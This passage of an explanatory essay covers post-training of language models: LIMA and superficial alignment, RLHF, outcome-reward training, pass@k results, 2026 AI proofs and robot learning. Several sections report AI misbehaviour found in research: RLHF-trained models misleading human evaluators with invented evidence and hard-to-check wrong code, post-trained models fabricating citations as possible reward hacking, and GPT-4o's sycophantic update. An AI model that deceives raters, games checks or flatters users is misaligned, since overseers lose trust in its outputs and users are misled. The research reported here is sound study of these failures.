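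Researchers who test only a tuned model may therefore underestimate what it learned from human text, as the results for the two versions of Qwen3 8B in *The Grounding Gap* suggest.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case that post-training adds almost nothing to a model's knowledge. They trained a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer pairs, without human ratings. Three quarters of the pairs came from internet forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

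Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. Their model, LIMA, supports this particularly well, because it could hold a coherent conversation even though none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a dialogue. Adding just 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

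But the evidence consists mostly of people's preferences, which reward a good format. GPT-4's answers also won outright in more than half of the comparisons. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 general examples like LIMA's with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The model trained on the specific task did far better at it, so the gain came from more than a chatty format. The examples might have added knowledge, or they might only have taught the model to apply methods already present in its earlier training text.

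Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces them with a quantity researchers can estimate, the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance out of a model. A long program means the ability is hard to reach, even if the model has what it needs. In tests on two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, much shorter programs reached the same strong performance after post-training. This supports Zhou and colleagues' idea that post-training exposes abilities the model already has, and explains why post-training can still make a large practical difference.

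The word "superficial" has held up less well. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined cases where a model internally represents a property of a text but fails to report it when asked. Post-training made the reports worse, although the representation survived. The change involved weights in the early layers, not only the last steps before the output, and affected how the model used the text when processing the question. In a related earlier study, post-training had the opposite effect and gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing. Post-training can therefore deeply alter a model's access to information, for better or worse, without adding or deleting the information.

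### Answers that persuade

Raters reward what looks correct to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on their ratings makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and people with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

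| Training signal | Rise in people's approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | Wrong answers people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three conditions. After training, the models backed up wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

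The evaluators had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, much like raters who have never put a lime in water. For the programming result, the researchers used no human ratings in training and instead used the two simple tests to imitate what a hurried person would check. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows what happens when checking is difficult, and gives no reason to expect the same where raters can easily see a mistake.

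Citations are a realistic example of output that few people check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. The share of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. When asked for sources, post-trained models invented many more citations, while the three original base models invented slightly fewer. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that judged only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

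This seems to contradict InstructGPT's halved rate of invention, but the tasks differ. Ouyang and colleagues measured invention in tasks where the prompt contained the source, so a rater could check the output against it. Checking a legal reference takes a separate search. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Invention did not rise most where it should have under the hypothesis, and a model that simply follows instructions would also produce more citations when asked for them. A decisive test would have to change the reward during training.

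### Feedback from users: GPT-4o in April 2025

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions. Users know what they wanted, so their feedback may be closer to the interaction that reading lacks. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, became a large-scale test of user feedback when OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days, and later said that it had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

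In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

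The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because several things changed at once. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect feedback to produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, and an independent rater is less likely to have the same misconception. GPT-4o's users rated real conversations about real problems, but most could rate an answer before they had acted on the advice, which makes their ratings prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense.

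### Checking what someone means

Unlike reading, conversation also offers the chance to find out what the other person means. If someone asks how long to boil lemons, a cook would probably ask whether they are for marmalade or a cake. Checking what someone means in this way is called communicative grounding, and a model can do some of it without senses.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) had models write one speaker's next turn in conversations between people, including teaching and emotional support. They counted how often the models and the people asked for clarification, acknowledged what the other person had said or asked a follow-up question. The models did these things about three quarters less often than people did, and tended to carry on as if both speakers already understood each other. Training on example answers did not close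 the gap, and preference training made the models do these things even less often.

The usual way of collecting preferences could easily produce this. A rater compares one reply that gives boiling times with another that asks what the lemons are for. The first looks more helpful, and the rater never finds out that it ruined the user's marmalade. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a follow-up by Shaikh and another team, studied records of people's conversations with chatbots. The models were a third as likely as the people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns.

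Later researchers have therefore had replies judged later in the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi had raters compare first replies only after seeing how the conversation would continue. If the first reply was a clarifying question, raters also saw the user's response and the model's answer to it. Models trained on these preferences learned to ask about ambiguous questions and gave better final answers. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates several turns with an artificial user and rewards a reply for its effect on the whole conversation. In a trial with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

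The loss of communicative grounding therefore comes from rating single replies, not from human feedback in general. But much of the improvement in *CollabLLM* came from simulated users, whose replies draw on what another language model has learned from text. A real user can tell the model things that no simulation contains, such as that the lemons are small and have been in the fridge for a month.

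## What changes when the world, not a rater, gives the feedback

A rater who wrongly believes that limes float can train a model to say so. Outcome rewards replace the rater with an automatic checker, which scores each of the model's attempts 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Researchers usually call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One training step on a program

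Suppose a model's task is to write a function that takes the weights of the lemons in a crate and returns the median. The model writes eight programs, and the training system runs each one on several lists with known medians. Two programs pass every test. The other six fail because they don't average the two middle weights when the number of lemons is even.

A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

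advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the passing programs more probable and those of the failing programs less probable, in proportion to these advantages. On the next attempt, perhaps three programs in eight will pass.

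If all eight programs fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn.

Coding agents run programs as they work, so they get more detailed feedback than a pass or a fail, which doesn't show what went wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a fault in a software project. It writes a change, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Developers can later train the model on its successful and failed attempts. Unlike an answer in standard RLHF, the agent's action affects what it sees next. Even when the computer reports an error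 accurately, the agent can still misjudge its cause.

### What the tests touch

The tests run the model's programs on a working computer, so a program that divides by zero will crash, however convincing it looks to a rater. Outcome training therefore supplies the program results that Bender and Koller's imaginary Java model lacked. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this training could select internal states because they carry information about what programs do, without relying on what a rater believes. For agents, they leave open whether such content would belong to the model, to the whole system, or to the repeated exchange between the model and its tools.

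When a model is trained on whether its code passes tests, people still choose the tasks and write the tests, so their mistakes about anything outside the computer can still reach the model. Suppose a programmer who thinks ripe lemons are green writes the tests for a program that sorts lemons by ripeness. A program that ranks green lemons as the ripest will pass, and training will reinforce it, because the tests never involve real lemons.

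In mathematics, the checker usually compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. Proof checkers are stricter because they test every step against fixed rules. In both cases, the part of the world that gives the feedback is a computer or a formal system.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

Outcome training clearly raises the share of problems that models solve at the first attempt. It is less clear whether the models can then solve problems that were previously beyond them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

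pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on the first attempt, but the base model can solve both problems given enough attempts.

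Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models led at first, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing abilities more reliable but had not added new ones.

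Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, since hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes hit it by chance. They read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that the models had found hardest but had sometimes solved. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25.

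Rewarding correct answers can make some of them disappear. If training exactly maximised reward minus the penalty for drift, every correct answer would become more probable, but real training uses only a few attempts per problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that a group of eight attempts contains no success 43% of the time if the model solves the problem in one attempt out of ten, and 92% of the time if it solves it in one out of a hundred. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same parameters, which can make a rare correct solution even rarer before training has had a chance to reinforce it.

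*ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and that longer training could extend what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, compared the resulting models with their base model question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. Across about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved.

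The gains were real on some tasks. One puzzle asks the model to colour a network of 20 points so that no two linked points match. The first ProRL model solved 88% of these puzzles at the first attempt, while the base model solved none. But the base model solved 37% with 512 attempts and 90% with 4,096, so a comparison that stopped at 512 would have shown a much larger gain in ability.

In two studies, imitation did more than outcome rewards to widen the range of problems a model could solve. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model in two ways on the same collection of problems. With 256 attempts, the version that imitated worked solutions solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests. The version trained on outcomes solved fewer on four of them, although it often did better on the first attempt. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model's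 reasoning could enable a model to solve problems its base model could not.

### When practice does add something

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in ordinary outcome training, the model became able to solve some of them, but as training continued it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total hid the gain. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, though rarely.

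Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This was possible because their reward counts a failure as −1, so training makes failed attempts less probable even when no attempt succeeds. The training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. The total decline in earlier studies therefore came partly from continued practice on problems the model could already solve.

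Cai and colleagues used text to get their models past the same obstacle. In each of three rounds, they had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the weaker model could solve, trained the weaker model to imitate those solutions, and then resumed training on outcome rewards. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points.

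All these experiments started from models whose earlier training text is largely unknown, so a skill that seems new may already have been in that text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps. Outcome training on problems of that length improved only the models' success on the first attempt. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, also helped them with problems of 15 to 20 steps, which they had almost always failed to solve even with 128 attempts.

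The same study shows how much outcome training depended on pre-training. The team changed the subject matter of some problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, outcome training failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even to 20-step problems, although every pre-training example in that setting had only two steps.

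In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar dependence on the methods a model already knows. They taught models to solve equations by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suited one of two kinds of problem. After outcome training, models that knew both methods learned which to use and exceeded 95% accuracy, while models that knew only one levelled off at 50% to 60% and never invented the other.

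Some of the improvement in such studies has little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a short period of outcome training mainly taught a small model to set out its work and present its answer in the form the checker required. Much longer training raised the share of correct answers, counted regardless of format, from 30% to 41%.

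The line between reliability and ability is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will get all 100 right about once in 10^30 attempts, which is effectively never. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof about once in 170 attempts, though no single step is new to it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that outcome training creates abilities in this way, by improving the parts of a task until the model can complete the whole.

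*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that outcome training on a number game let models combine familiar operations in arrangements they had never practised.

### Proofs and paid work in 2026

The models in these experiments are small, with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading systems of 2026 have done things nobody had done before. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that the proof comes with a version for the proof checker Lean, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called its construction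 completely new. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results refute the idea that a system which starts from human writing can only repeat or rearrange what people already know. They don't show that outcome rewards alone made the difference, because the leading models also learn from ratings, images and far more text than the models in the experiments. The proofs also draw on human mathematics. For example, OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions rests on earlier work that OpenAI did not properly credit, according to the outside committee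 that examined the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

Mathematics is an especially favourable case because a computer can check the result, which it can't do for most paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents have therefore also improved at work that a computer can't check, though the best one still falls short of the professional on most projects.

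Neither kind of result tests touch or movement. An agent can produce the symbols in a proof or the files in a freelance project without handling a physical object.

### Feedback from objects

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, learn in a way that is closer to how people learn by handling things. They take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the lemon in the bowl", and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it on records of robots at work. Examples include Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Coelho Mollo and Millière think success with real objects can shape what such a model's internal states are about.

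Whether a robot's training includes feedback from the world depends on how developers score it. In the most common method, a person steers the robot by remote control and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. If the recording shows the gripper closing to five centimetres around a lemon, the loss measures how far the model's movement differs from that one. The loss would be the same whether the model's grip held the lemon or dropped it. This method is much like pre-training, with movements in place of words. The lemon influences the training only because the operator had to hold a real one. Sutton's objection to imitation therefore applies to many robots as well as to text-only models.

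Experiments with these robots also suggest what earlier training on text and images contributes. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained one version of their model on robot data alone, and it performed very poorly. The full model succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which was not built on a model already trained on web text and images. When asked for something to use as a hammer, RT-2 chose a rock, a connection it could hardly have learned from its robot data. Web training helped it apply its skills to new objects and instructions, but it learned no movements beyond those in the robot recordings.

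*π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports a similar division. Leaving out the web data (images with text) hurt performance most when the robot had to identify kinds of objects that were missing from its robot data. Text and images seem to help a robot work out which object to pick up, and recordings of movement teach it how to pick it up.

Some robots now learn from results too. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), Physical Intelligence let a later π model practise tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, and trained it on its own successes and failures and on corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. How the coffee and laundry turned out now affected the reward directly, which makes this the nearest physical counterpart to running a program's tests. However, the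 robot practised chosen tasks, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

### How the predictions have fared

Sutton predicted that systems that learn from experience throughout will overtake those that begin with human text. This has not happened in language or mathematics, but he set no date, so it may still. His stronger claim, that imitation provides no real prior knowledge, looks wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a little training on text from the right setting determined whether later practice worked at all, and RT-2 depended heavily on what it had learned before it controlled a robot. Both results fit Karpathy's description of pre-training as a substitute for evolution.

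Silver and Sutton's joint prediction has held up better. They expected rewards based on results to take systems beyond what people already know, and the proofs of 2026 fit that prediction. But in the small-scale experiments, training on outcomes often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while imitation widened it. Outcome training helped most when the model could already succeed occasionally or was shown a few solutions.

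LeCun's distinction between symbols and physical detail also holds up so far. The greatest successes have come in mathematics and on computers, where he expected language models to do well, and RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. His broadest claim, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, is now hard to test because no leading developer relies on text alone.

Other complaints about training on text apply to robots too. Sutton's complaint that a model stops learning once its training ends would apply to a robot trained on a million hours of recorded movement if its parameters stayed fixed after it left the laboratory. Successful attempts at hard problems can also be scarce for robots. If a robot drops the lemon in all eight attempts, GRPO gets no learning signal, just as when all eight programs written by a language model fail.
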